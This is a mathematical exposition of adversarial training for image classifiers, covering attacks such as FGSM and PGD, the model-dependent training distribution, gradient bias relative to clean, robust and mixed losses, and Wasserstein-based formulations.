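# Adversarial training as a shift of the training distribution, and the gradient bias that follows

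## What adversarial training does, and what it means for its gradient to be biased

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. At each training step, an algorithm alters some or all of the examples to raise the current model's loss, and the model learns from the altered examples with their original labels. Gonçalves et al. (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, call it the most widely used strategy for improving robustness. The altered examples no longer follow the original data distribution, and because the alterations depend on the model, their distribution shifts again whenever the model changes. Whether the resulting gradient is biased depends on which loss the training is meant to minimise.

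### Ordinary training

A classifier takes an input x, say an image, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on a vector of parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on x when the right label is y. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Examples come from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), the clean distribution, and ordinary supervised training tries to make the expected loss small:

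R(θ) = E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

This is the clean loss. Nobody can compute it exactly, because all one has of D is a sample. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gets round the difficulty by drawing a small random batch of examples, averaging the gradients of their losses with respect to θ, and moving θ a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η g_t,

where g_t is the batch average and η the learning rate. According to Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, the method has traditionally played a central role in large-scale machine learning. On any one batch g_t misses the true gradient ∇R(θ_t), but its expectation over random batches is exactly that gradient, so the misses tend to cancel.

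### Adversarial examples and the inner maximisation

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with a change too small to see that alters a network's prediction. Images built to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the effect to linearity. If a model adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see therefore produce a large change in the sum.

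Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the same idea to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of images altered this way, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Training on such images reduced this error to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped (the error was 86.2% and 90.4% for two versions of the noise), so it matters that the perturbations are worst-case rather than random.

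Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard form, a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of R_adv(θ), where R_adv(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance by which an input may move in a stated norm. For images the norm is usually the maximum norm, which caps the change in each pixel separately. R_adv is the robust loss, and the search for δ inside it is the inner maximisation. (One can also write the problem as training against the worst distribution within a certain distance of D.)

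For a linear model the inner maximisation is easy. As Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows, a perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε can shift the model's score by anything from −ε‖θ‖ to +ε‖θ‖ and no further, so a search over many dimensions collapses to the choice of one number. For a neural network no such shortcut exists, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes the exact solution as very difficult to find. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in the maximum norm runs as follows:

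1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Holding θ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step in the direction of that gradient's sign.
4. If a coordinate has ended up more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the last point.

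Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found the final losses tightly clustered, without outliers. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist, but this is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would get no closer to the true maximum. Their results also show a shortfall at the settings they used for training: the CIFAR-10 model got 50.0% of images right against the 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein ran a stronger set of attacks, AutoAttack, against 49 published defences and got lower robust accuracy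 than originally reported in all but one case. These figures concern testing. When the attack is weak during training, the model takes its gradient at the wrong point.

### A distribution that moves with the model

Whatever the attack, one can treat it as a map. Write A_θ(x, y) for the point it returns when it starts from x with label y and faces the model with parameters θ. The map sends the pair (x, y) to (A_θ(x, y), y): the input moves and the label stays. Apply it to examples from D and the results follow a new distribution, D_θ, which Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, call the induced distribution. (If the attack starts at random, the map also takes a random seed, and D_θ averages over seeds.)

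One step of adversarial training then consists of drawing a batch from D, applying A_θ to it with the current θ, averaging the gradients ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x′, y) at the moved inputs x′, and updating θ. The gradient treats each x′ as fixed data, so, as Tian and Mao point out, the update is an ordinary gradient step on a sample from D_θ, computed the same way as in clean training. But the step changes θ, and the attack depends on θ, so the next batch of moved inputs comes from a different distribution.

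For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives each input x the score θx. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the loss fall as yθx rises. The worst perturbation is then −ε·y·sign(θ). When θ is positive, this moves every positive example left by ε and every negative example right by ε, and when θ is negative, the directions reverse. D_θ therefore stays the same as long as θ keeps its sign, but if an update takes θ from 0.01 to −0.01, every example in the training distribution jumps by 2ε.

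In real networks, the training distribution shifts enough to matter. Tian and Mao saved the model at intervals during PGD training on CIFAR-10, used each saved model to perturb the training and test images, and trained a new network from scratch on each perturbed training set. Test error rose from 3.6% with the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% with the 120th. The later induced distributions were much harder to generalise from than the earlier ones, although the clean images were the same.

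This kind of feedback also occurs outside security. A bank's credit model, for example, can lead applicants to change the features it scores. The field of performative prediction studies such cases, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) places adversarial training within it as a form of repeated gradient descent, in which each step takes the gradient on the current induced distribution and ignores that distribution's dependence on θ. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same omission in FGSM in 2014. The derivative of its sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot take into account how the attack will respond to a change in the parameters. The omission is harmless in some cases, but this has to be checked. For an exact attack, Danskin's theorem gives the conditions.

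Some researchers avoid using a training distribution that changes with the model. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses a two-stage substitute: train one classifier on clean data, attack it once, and train a second classifier on the result. Keeping the distribution fixed makes the theory easier but leaves out the interaction between model and attack.

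### Bias needs a target

Besides the clean loss R and the robust loss R_adv there is a third candidate for what training should minimise, the mixed loss

R_α(θ) = (1 − α) R(θ) + α R_adv(θ).

Here α is the adversarial share, between 0 and 1. The mixed loss equals the clean loss when α = 0 and the robust loss when α = 1.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split a gradient estimate into three parts:

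g = ∇f(θ) + b(θ) + n(θ, ξ).

The function f is the target loss, which we want to minimise. The noise n depends on the random draw ξ and averages to zero. The bias b is the error that remains after averaging. If the examples are independent, quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of the noise but does not change the bias. Because f appears in the formula, b is defined only once f is specified.

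Suppose clean examples carry weight 1 − α in a batch and attacked examples carry weight α. Let c be the clean gradient ∇R(θ), r the robust gradient ∇R_adv(θ), and a the expected gradient at the points the attack actually returns. The expected batch gradient is then (1 − α)c + αa, and its bias relative to each target is the difference between it and that target's gradient. The last column uses invented numbers for a single parameter, with c = 2, r = 3, a = 2.8 and α = 0.5, so the batch gradient averages 2.4.

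| Target loss | Bias of the batch gradient | What the error consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, R | α(a − c) | The adversarial part | 2.4 − 2 = +0.4 |
| Robust, R_adv | (1 − α)(c − r) + α(a − r) | The clean part, and any failure of the attack | 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 |
| Mixed, R_α | α(a − r) | Only the failure of the attack | 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 |

All three rows use the same batch. The contrast is clearest when every example in the batch is attacked (α = 1) and the attack's gradient matches the robust one (a = r = 3). The batch gradient then has no bias relative to the robust loss but a bias of 1 relative to the clean loss. Two people can therefore disagree about whether adversarial training uses biased gradients and both be right, if they measure bias against different targets.

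### Where mixed training came from

Training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples predates the min-max formulation. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equally weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples. (Their α is the weight of the clean term, so it corresponds to 1 − α here.) The even split was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other. Part of its appeal was that it reduced the error on unperturbed digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

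Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the idea to ImageNet, a far larger image collection, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). In each batch of 32, they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions and gave each of those a relative weight of 0.3. Half the images were adversarial, but their share of the total weight in the loss, which corresponds to α, was 0.3 × 16 / (16 + 0.3 × 16), or about 0.23.

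Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked examples (α = 1). A year later Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, went back to a mixture because it helped keep accuracy on clean images. They minimised R + R_adv, which is twice R_α at α = 0.5, so the minimiser is the same and the gradient is twice as long. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, wrote the whole family as one update rule with a trade-off factor corresponding to α, which is 0 for clean training, 1/2 for the half-and-half loss and 1 for PGD training.

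The third row of the table holds only if the attacked examples are a fair sample of D before the attack moves them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) deliberately use a different sample. To save computation, they attack only a quarter of each batch, favouring images close to the model's decision boundary, and they do not reweight to correct for this. Their gradient would therefore be biased relative to R_α even if the attack were perfect. Bias measures the distance from a stated target, so a biased method can still produce the better model. On CIFAR-10, their model classified 40.25% of images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 30.23% for a model trained with a quarter chosen at random.

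The analysis of an adversarial training scheme starts with the training distribution D_θ, which depends on the attack, its budget and norm, and the examples it is applied to. D_θ determines which population loss the updates actually lower, and this may not be the loss one set out to minimise. Once the target is settled, one can measure the error in the gradient and look for a bound on it. The bound then goes into a convergence theorem, where a bias that never shrinks leaves an error floor that neither longer training nor smaller steps will remove. The mixture comes last because changing α changes both the target and the bias.

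## Writing down the distribution the model is trained on

Any average over the induced distribution D_θ is an average over D of the attacked examples,

E_{D_θ}[ f(x, y) ] = E_D[ f(A_θ(x, y), y) ],

for whatever function f one cares about. That is enough to run the training. It helps less with analysing it, because A_θ is usually the end point of a few PGD steps and nobody has a formula for it. The usual way out is to forget the particular attack, describe the set of all distributions an attacker could produce, and study the worst member of that set. Several such sets are in use. They differ in how far a single example may travel and in whether the examples share a budget.

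### A separate limit for each example

A coupling of D and Q describes a way to move the mass of D to obtain Q. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs of examples, (x, y) and (x′, y′), in which the first follows D and the second follows Q. The distance W_∞(D, Q) is the smallest r for which some coupling moves no mass further than r, ignoring events of probability zero. In adversarial training, the distance between two examples is ‖x − x′‖ if their labels agree and infinite if they differ, so a coupling that moves mass only a finite distance never changes a label.

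With this distance, the robust loss has a second description:

R_adv(θ) = max over Q with W_∞(D, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

The attacker perturbs each example separately on the left side of the equality, and picks a whole distribution from a ball around D on the right. Pydi and Jog prove the equality in a general form in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019), and Weigand, Roith and Burger give a shorter proof for continuous losses in *Adversarial flows* (2024).

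Fix θ, and let A*(x, y) be an input within ε of x at which the loss is highest. Let D* be the distribution of (A*(x, y), y). Pairing each clean example with its moved version gives a coupling of D and D* in which no example moves further than ε, so W_∞(D, D*) ≤ ε. The expected loss under D* is E_D[ ℓ(θ; A*(x, y), y) ] by the averaging rule above, and this equals R_adv(θ). Since D* is in the ball, the maximum expected loss over the ball is at least R_adv(θ).

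For the other half, let Q be any distribution in the ball. Some coupling of D and Q keeps every label and moves no mass farther than ε. (The definition gives a coupling that stays within ε + 1/n for each n, and Pydi and Jog use compactness to obtain a limit.) In each coupled pair (x, x′), x′ lies within ε of x, so the loss at x′ is at most the highest loss within ε of x. Averaging over the pairs gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ R_adv(θ), so the maximum over the ball is also at most R_adv(θ).

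The proof requires the labels to stay fixed. If a plan could change a label at finite cost, Q might contain examples with the wrong label, which the inner maximisation does not include, and the second half of the proof would fail. The infinite cost of changing a label also fixes the share of each class, as Weigand and colleagues point out. Pydi and Jog get the same effect by giving each class its own W_∞ ball.

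The proof also requires A*, which picks one maximiser for each example, to be a measurable function. Otherwise, the distribution of the moved examples is undefined. Weigand and colleagues obtain such a function from the measurable maximum theorem, which requires a loss that is continuous in x and a closed, bounded set of perturbations. Cross-entropy on an ordinary neural network satisfies the continuity requirement. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, jumps at the decision boundary and may have no maximiser. Pydi and Jog also cover this case by letting the attacker perturb at random and defining the robust loss as the supremum over all random attacks that stay within the budget.

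PGD only approximates A*, but its perturbations stay within the budget. Its D_θ therefore lies in the same ball, and the expected loss under D_θ is at most R_adv(θ). The gap depends on how strong the attack is.

W_∞ can also be smaller than the distance an attack moved the inputs. Suppose positive examples are at 0 and 0.1 in equal numbers, and an attack with ε = 0.1 swaps them. Every input has moved by 0.1, but the distribution is unchanged, so W_∞(D, D_θ) = 0. This doesn't affect the expected loss, which depends only on where the examples end up.

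The W_∞ ball is the right set when an attacker alters inputs one at a time, each within the same limit. Most work on image attacks assumes this.

### A budget the examples share

For finite p, the Wasserstein distance W_p replaces the longest move with a kind of average:

W_p(D, Q) = ( min over couplings of E[ d^p ] )^{1/p},

where d is the distance between the two examples in a pair. An average never exceeds the maximum, so W_p ≤ W_∞, and the W_p ball of radius ε contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius. Its worst distribution is at least as bad, which means that the largest expected loss over the W_p ball is R_adv(θ) or more.

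Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove this and work out what the extra freedom amounts to. On a sample of n examples, the attacker's problem is, up to a small error,

maximise (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x̃_i, y_i) subject to (1/n) Σ ‖x̃_i − x_i‖^p ≤ ε^p.

If all the examples but one stay where they are, that one can move by n^{1/p}ε. With p = 2 and 10,000 examples, this is 100ε. (The error arises because the true optimum may split one example in two, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.)

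For small ε there is a formula for how the attacker spends the budget. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, show that if the loss has bounded slope in x, its worst-case value over the W_p ball is

R(θ) + ε ( E[ ‖∇_x ℓ‖_*^q ] )^{1/q} + terms much smaller than ε, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. The matching attack moves each input by a distance proportional to ‖∇_x ℓ‖_*^{q−1}. At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so every input moves by ε, and in the maximum norm this attack is FGSM.

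At p = 2, the distance an example moves grows with the size of its gradient. Suppose half the examples have a gradient of length 1 and the other half have one of length 3. Under the W_∞ limit, all of them move by ε, and the average loss rises by 2ε. Under W_2, the first half moves by 0.45ε and the second by 1.34ε, and the average loss rises by 2.24ε.

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy, rather than raise the loss, would distribute the perturbation budget differently across images. Bai and colleagues note that images near the decision boundary need only a small perturbation, which leaves more of the budget for images further away, and that perturbing an image the model already gets wrong doesn't lower accuracy. Cross-entropy can still increase on those images, so they attacked with a loss that is zero on misclassified images, and it worked better.

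One reason to train against an attacker who can move a few points a long way is that a W_p ball can also cover the difference between the training sample and the population. Staib and Jegelka argue this using the triangle inequality. For large n, the sample lies close to D in W_p, say within ε₁. A ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the sample then contains every distribution within ε₂ of D, including the result of every pointwise attack of budget ε₂ on fresh data.

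The Wasserstein guarantee can be very cautious. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, compare two bounds for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(θ·x + b)}, which is zero for examples classified correctly with enough margin. Their bound for pointwise attacks adds to the clean loss ε‖θ‖_* times the fraction of training examples whose hinge loss is positive under attack. The corresponding Wasserstein bound adds the full ε‖θ‖_*. If a good robust classifier leaves only 2% of examples with positive loss under attack, the Wasserstein term is fifty times the pointwise one. With p = 1, this is because the attacker can use the budget of all the well-protected examples on a single example whose loss is positive.

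Staib and Jegelka trained models on MNIST against W_2, W_3, W_4 and W_7 attackers. As p grew, the distances that individual examples moved clustered more tightly around the common value of 0.1, consistent with the theory. However, the most accurate model against an iterated version of FGSM was the one trained on that same pointwise attack, not one trained against the stronger W_p attackers. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may have missed the optimum, or that the W_p-trained models may have given up some pointwise robustness to counter the stronger attacker.

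### A price on distance in place of a cap

Finding the worst distribution in a W_p ball is intractable for a deep network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the cap and charge the attacker for distance. With half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost and γ as the price, each example contributes

φ_γ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of { ℓ(θ; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² }.

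For a continuous loss, the capped and the priced problems are linked by a duality formula:

sup over Q with W_2(D, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γε²/2 + E_D[ φ_γ(θ; x, y) ] }.

A short argument shows that the left side is at most the right. Let Q be in the ball, and take a coupling whose mean squared distance is at most ε². Then γ(ε²/2 − E[½‖x′ − x‖²]) is nonnegative, so adding it to E_Q[ℓ] gives an upper bound on E_Q[ℓ]. This bound equals γε²/2 + E[ ℓ(θ; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² ], which is at most γε²/2 + E_D[φ_γ] by the definition of φ_γ. The argument holds for every Q in the ball and every γ, which proves the inequality. The reverse inequality is harder, and Sinha and colleagues prove it for convex, continuous costs.

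One could now look for the γ that matches a given ε. Sinha and colleagues instead fix γ and minimise E_D[φ_γ], because a high enough price makes the attacker's problem easy. Suppose that the gradient ∇_x ℓ is L-Lipschitz: when x moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. The loss then curves upward by at most L in any direction, while the penalty curves upward by exactly γ. Their difference, g(x′) = ℓ(θ; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖², satisfies

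g(x″) ≤ g(x′) + ⟨∇g(x′), x″ − x′⟩ − ((γ − L)/2) ‖x″ − x′‖².

When γ > L, the last term makes g strongly concave, so g has a single maximum and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate.

In one dimension, with ℓ = (L/2)x² and L = 1, the penalized loss peaks at x′ = γx/(γ − 1). The attacker moves x by a tenth of its value when γ = 11 and doubles it when γ = 2. When γ ≤ 1 there is no peak, and the attacker can always increase the penalized loss by moving x farther.

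Strong concavity also tames the movement of the training distribution. Sinha and colleagues show that if θ changes from θ₁ to θ₂, the peak for a given example moves by at most (L′/(γ − L))‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, where L′ limits how fast ∇_x ℓ changes with θ. Pairing the two moved versions of every clean example then gives

W_∞(D_{θ₁}, D_{θ₂}) ≤ (L′/(γ − L)) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

A small update thus produces a small shift, and the same smoothness lets Sinha and colleagues prove that their training converges. A hard cap does not guarantee a small shift, as the jump of 2ε in the one-parameter classifier showed.

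However, the penalised form is best suited to small Euclidean perturbations and smooth networks. A large penalty γ keeps the perturbations small, and Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness. The loss also has to be smooth in x, which rules out networks built from ReLU units (the common activation max{0, u}, which has a kink at zero). For those networks, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. Staib and Jegelka point out that no formula gives the γ that corresponds to a chosen ε, and that in the maximum norm the gradient of the penalty is typically zero in all but one coordinate. A few steps of ascent therefore alter only a few pixels, whereas the true worst case alters all of them.

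### A distribution of perturbations around each input

An attacker may also randomise on purpose. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, worry that a model trained on one attack learns to resist the patterns of that attack and fails against others. In their scheme every example has its own distribution p of perturbations within the budget, and training solves

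min over θ of E_D[ max over p of E_{δ∼p}[ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ] ].

We now sample from the induced distribution by drawing an example from D and then a perturbation from that example's p. The induced distribution still lies in the W_∞ ball of radius ε around D.

As it stands, the extra generality makes no difference. The average loss under p cannot exceed the highest loss within the budget, and a p that puts all its mass on one maximiser reaches that highest loss. If several maximisers tie, p may spread over them, but the average loss stays the same. The inner problem is therefore equivalent to the original inner maximisation, and the scheme is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training.

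To prevent this, Dong and colleagues add λH(p) to the inner objective, where H(p) = −E[log p(δ)] is the entropy of p and λ sets its weight. The entropy of a single point is minus infinity, so p has to spread out. If p may be any density within the budget, the optimal p(δ) is proportional to exp(ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)/λ). Suppose x has one dimension and the loss rises with slope s. With λ = sε, the average perturbation is 0.31ε. With a λ one tenth as large, it is 0.90ε, and as λ goes to zero, all the mass moves to δ = ε. For any λ above zero, the expected loss in this example stays below the worst case.

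In practice, Dong and colleagues restrict p to families they can sample from. In the simplest family, each pixel's perturbation is ε·tanh(u), with u drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the attack adjusts. Estimating the gradient from k samples makes training about k times slower than PGD training, so they also train a second network to output the distributions directly.

On 100 test images and an ordinarily trained model, perturbed images drawn from the learned distributions were an average Euclidean distance of 1.95 apart, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. The two attacks were about equally strong. The learned distributions therefore cover somewhat more of the space, though the images PGD produces also vary to some extent.

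### Which distance to use for the shift

Wasserstein distances depend on how far mass has to move. Total variation, another common distance between distributions, is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on how far the mass moves. The table compares the two kinds of distance on simple shifts. The last row is for a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, with distances measured in the maximum norm.

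| Shift | Total variation | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the mass moves from 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% of the mass moves from 0 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| A standard normal variable moves by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3,072 independent standard normal variables each move by 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the two distributions have no points in common, so total variation is at its maximum however small the move. Digital images are similar because their pixel values come from a grid of 256 levels, and an attack that moves pixels by half a level takes every image off the grid. The last row shows that smoothness does little to keep total variation small in high dimensions, because many small shifts add up to a difference that is easy to detect.

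This matters for a bound that Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, use to motivate a defence. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, they prove that

adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + 2 · (total variation between D and D_θ).

The proof requires one labelling function to be correct on both clean and perturbed inputs, so no input can lie within the perturbation budget of clean examples from both classes. The two risks are then probabilities of the same event, the classifier being wrong, under two distributions. They therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions, and the bound does not need the factor of 2.

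The bound is correct but often uninformative. A risk never exceeds 1, so the inequality holds trivially once total variation reaches ½, or 1 without the factor of 2. In the 3,072-dimensional example, total variation reaches ½ when each coordinate has moved by about 0.024 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues describe the setting as a toy one. Total variation is hard to estimate from samples, so their defence instead uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities within and between two samples. The theorem's bound does not cover this measure, so it does not explain why the defence did well in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

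A Wasserstein distance gives a more useful bound where the loss is well behaved. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance in x, then within each pair of a coupling it changes by at most K‖x′ − x‖. Averaging gives

E_{D_θ}[ℓ] ≤ R(θ) + K · W_1(D, D_θ) ≤ R(θ) + Kε.

The bound shrinks as the budget shrinks. It does not apply to the 0–1 loss, which has no finite K, and K can be large for a deep network.

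### Frozen and moving shifts

All of these constructions describe the shift at a single θ. To describe training, we must also specify whether the shift changes as θ does. With a frozen shift, we attack the data once using fixed reference parameters θ₀, then minimise E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] over D_{θ₀}, which is ordinary supervised learning on a new dataset. With a moving shift, the batch at step t comes from D_{θ_t}, as in standard adversarial training. D_{θ₀} and D_{θ_t} are each within ε of D in W_∞, so they are at most 2ε apart.

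The two-stage analysis in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026) holds the shift fixed to get exact formulas. The labels are +1 and −1 with equal probability, and each example has two features. The first always agrees with the label. The second, the spurious feature, agrees with probability ζ, just as a photograph of a water bird usually, but not always, has water in the background. Given the label and whether the spurious feature agrees with it, the features follow normal distributions with means ±μ₁ and ±μ₂ and covariance Σ. The linear classifiers predict the sign of w·z, where z holds both features.

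Let w₀ be the most accurate linear classifier on the clean data. The attack on w₀ moves every z to z − εyΔ, where Δ is w₀/‖w₀‖ in the Euclidean norm and sign(w₀) in the maximum norm. The frozen distribution therefore consists of the same normal clusters with shifted means, and a second classifier w has accuracy

½ [ 1 + ζ·erf( ((μ₁, μ₂) − εΔ)·w / √(2wᵀΣw) ) + (1 − ζ)·erf( ((μ₁, −μ₂) − εΔ)·w / √(2wᵀΣw) ) ]

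on it, where erf is the error function of the normal distribution. (The main text of the paper omits a factor of ½ that its appendix includes.) The best second classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight κ that solves

κ = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(κ) ),

where φ depends on ε, on Δ and on how well each feature separates the classes. Setting ε to 0 recovers the result for clean data.

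Solving the equation numerically for ε = 0.01 shows when the perturbation makes the second classifier rely more on the spurious feature, as measured by accuracy on balanced data, where that feature no longer predicts the label. Training on perturbed data lowers this accuracy in both norms if the correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes better than the first feature does. With a moderate correlation, maximum-norm perturbations raise accuracy over a wide range of settings. They can also raise it under a strong correlation if the first feature is easier to learn. Earlier work had described a simple trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

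The evidence linking the frozen solution to the one that standard adversarial training reaches is experimental, and none of these formulas relates the two. On two-dimensional synthetic data, a linear classifier trained on adversarial examples recomputed at every step showed the same pattern of gains and losses as the two-stage version.

This is a weak test. In the maximum norm, the attack on a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights, so as long as no weight changes sign, the moving distribution is the same as the frozen one and the agreement is almost automatic. In the Euclidean norm, the attack direction changes with the weights, so the comparison is more informative, but it still covers only one direction, shared by all examples.

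The paper leaves open the full theory of attacks at every step. It also leaves real data for later work, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real images are. In a neural network, the direction of attack differs from input to input and can change with each update, so the result of freezing the shift can depend heavily on the timing, as it did with Tian and Mao's CIFAR-10 checkpoints.

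## Identifying the population loss that training minimises

The population loss of a training recipe is the loss of one training step at fixed θ, averaged over everything the recipe draws at random: the clean examples, any random seeds in the attack, and any choice between the clean and attacked versions of an example. This average is a function of θ, and it may differ from the loss the recipe's designer intended.

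### Mixing by a sum or by a coin toss

One way to mix clean and adversarial training is to compute both losses on every example and add them:

(1 − α) ℓ(θ; x, y) + α ℓ(θ; A_θ(x, y), y).

Another is to toss a biased coin for each example, attack it with probability α, and use only the loss of the version that results. For any given example, the expected loss over the coin toss is exactly the sum above. Averaging over D therefore gives the same population loss for both recipes:

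(1 − α) R(θ) + α E_{D_θ}[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

If the attack is exact, the second expectation is R_adv(θ) and the total is R_α(θ). A weaker attack makes the total smaller. The two recipes also have the same expected gradient, provided both treat the attacked input as fixed data.

Let g_c and g_a be the gradients on the clean and attacked versions of one example. The coin-toss recipe adds α(1 − α)E‖g_a − g_c‖² to the variance of a single-example gradient, but it computes one gradient per example instead of two and runs the attack on only a share α of the examples.

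All of this assumes that an example's loss doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch. Batch normalisation violates this assumption because it rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch.

### Clean loss plus a gap

Adding and subtracting each example's clean loss splits the loss on the induced distribution into two parts:

E_{D_θ}[ℓ] = R(θ) + G(θ), where G(θ) = E_D[ ℓ(θ; A_θ(x, y), y) − ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

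G is the gap, the average amount by which the attack raises the loss. The mixed recipes above minimise R + αG.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding*, prove a version of this for data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated images. Let q_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to label y on input x, and let x′ be the augmented input. With cross-entropy, their theorem reads

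E[ −ln q_θ(y | x′) ] = E[ −ln q_θ(y | x) ] + E[ ln( q_θ(y | x) / q_θ(y | x′) ) ].

In the last term, they draw x first, then y given x and, separately, x′ given x. This is correct only if x′ is independent of y once x is known. A random rotation satisfies the condition because its angle has nothing to do with the label. An attack looks at the label to decide where to move the input, so it violates the condition whenever the same input can carry different labels. (If the input determines the label, the condition holds trivially, even for an attack.)

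For example, suppose an input at x = 0 has label +1 or −1 with equal probability, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−yθx)), and θε = 0.5. The attack moves the input to −ε if the label is positive and to +ε if it is negative. In both cases the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.97, so the gap is 0.28. If the label and the move were drawn independently, the move would lower the loss half the time, and the formula would give a gap of only 0.03.

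The per-example identity still holds, since it only requires each moved input to stay paired with its own original and label. For an exact attack, the gap is also never negative, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. PGD from a random start doesn't guarantee this, because it could return a point with a lower loss than the clean input. Keeping whichever of the two has the higher loss would fix this.

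For small budgets there is also a formula for the size of the gap. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) replaces the loss near x with its linear approximation, ℓ(θ; x, y) + ⟨∇_x ℓ, δ⟩. The largest value of ⟨∇_x ℓ, δ⟩ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖∇_x ℓ‖_*, by the definition of the dual norm. Averaging over D gives

G(θ) ≈ ε E[ ‖∇_x ℓ‖_* ],

which is also what the formula of Bai and colleagues gives at p = ∞. In the maximum norm, the dual norm adds up the absolute derivatives for all the pixels, so many small sensitivities can produce a large gap. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image had a derivative of size 0.01, an attack with ε = 8/255 would raise the loss by 0.96. The approximation ignores curvature, but its predictions closely matched the paper's experiments, and penalising the input gradient helped even against iterative attacks.

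To first order, the mixed loss is R + αεE[‖∇_x ℓ‖_*], so the share α and the budget ε matter only through their product. Attacking half the examples with ε = 8/255 is therefore similar to attacking all of them with ε = 4/255. The two differ more as the budget grows, because the second-order term scales with αε² and is twice as large in the first case.

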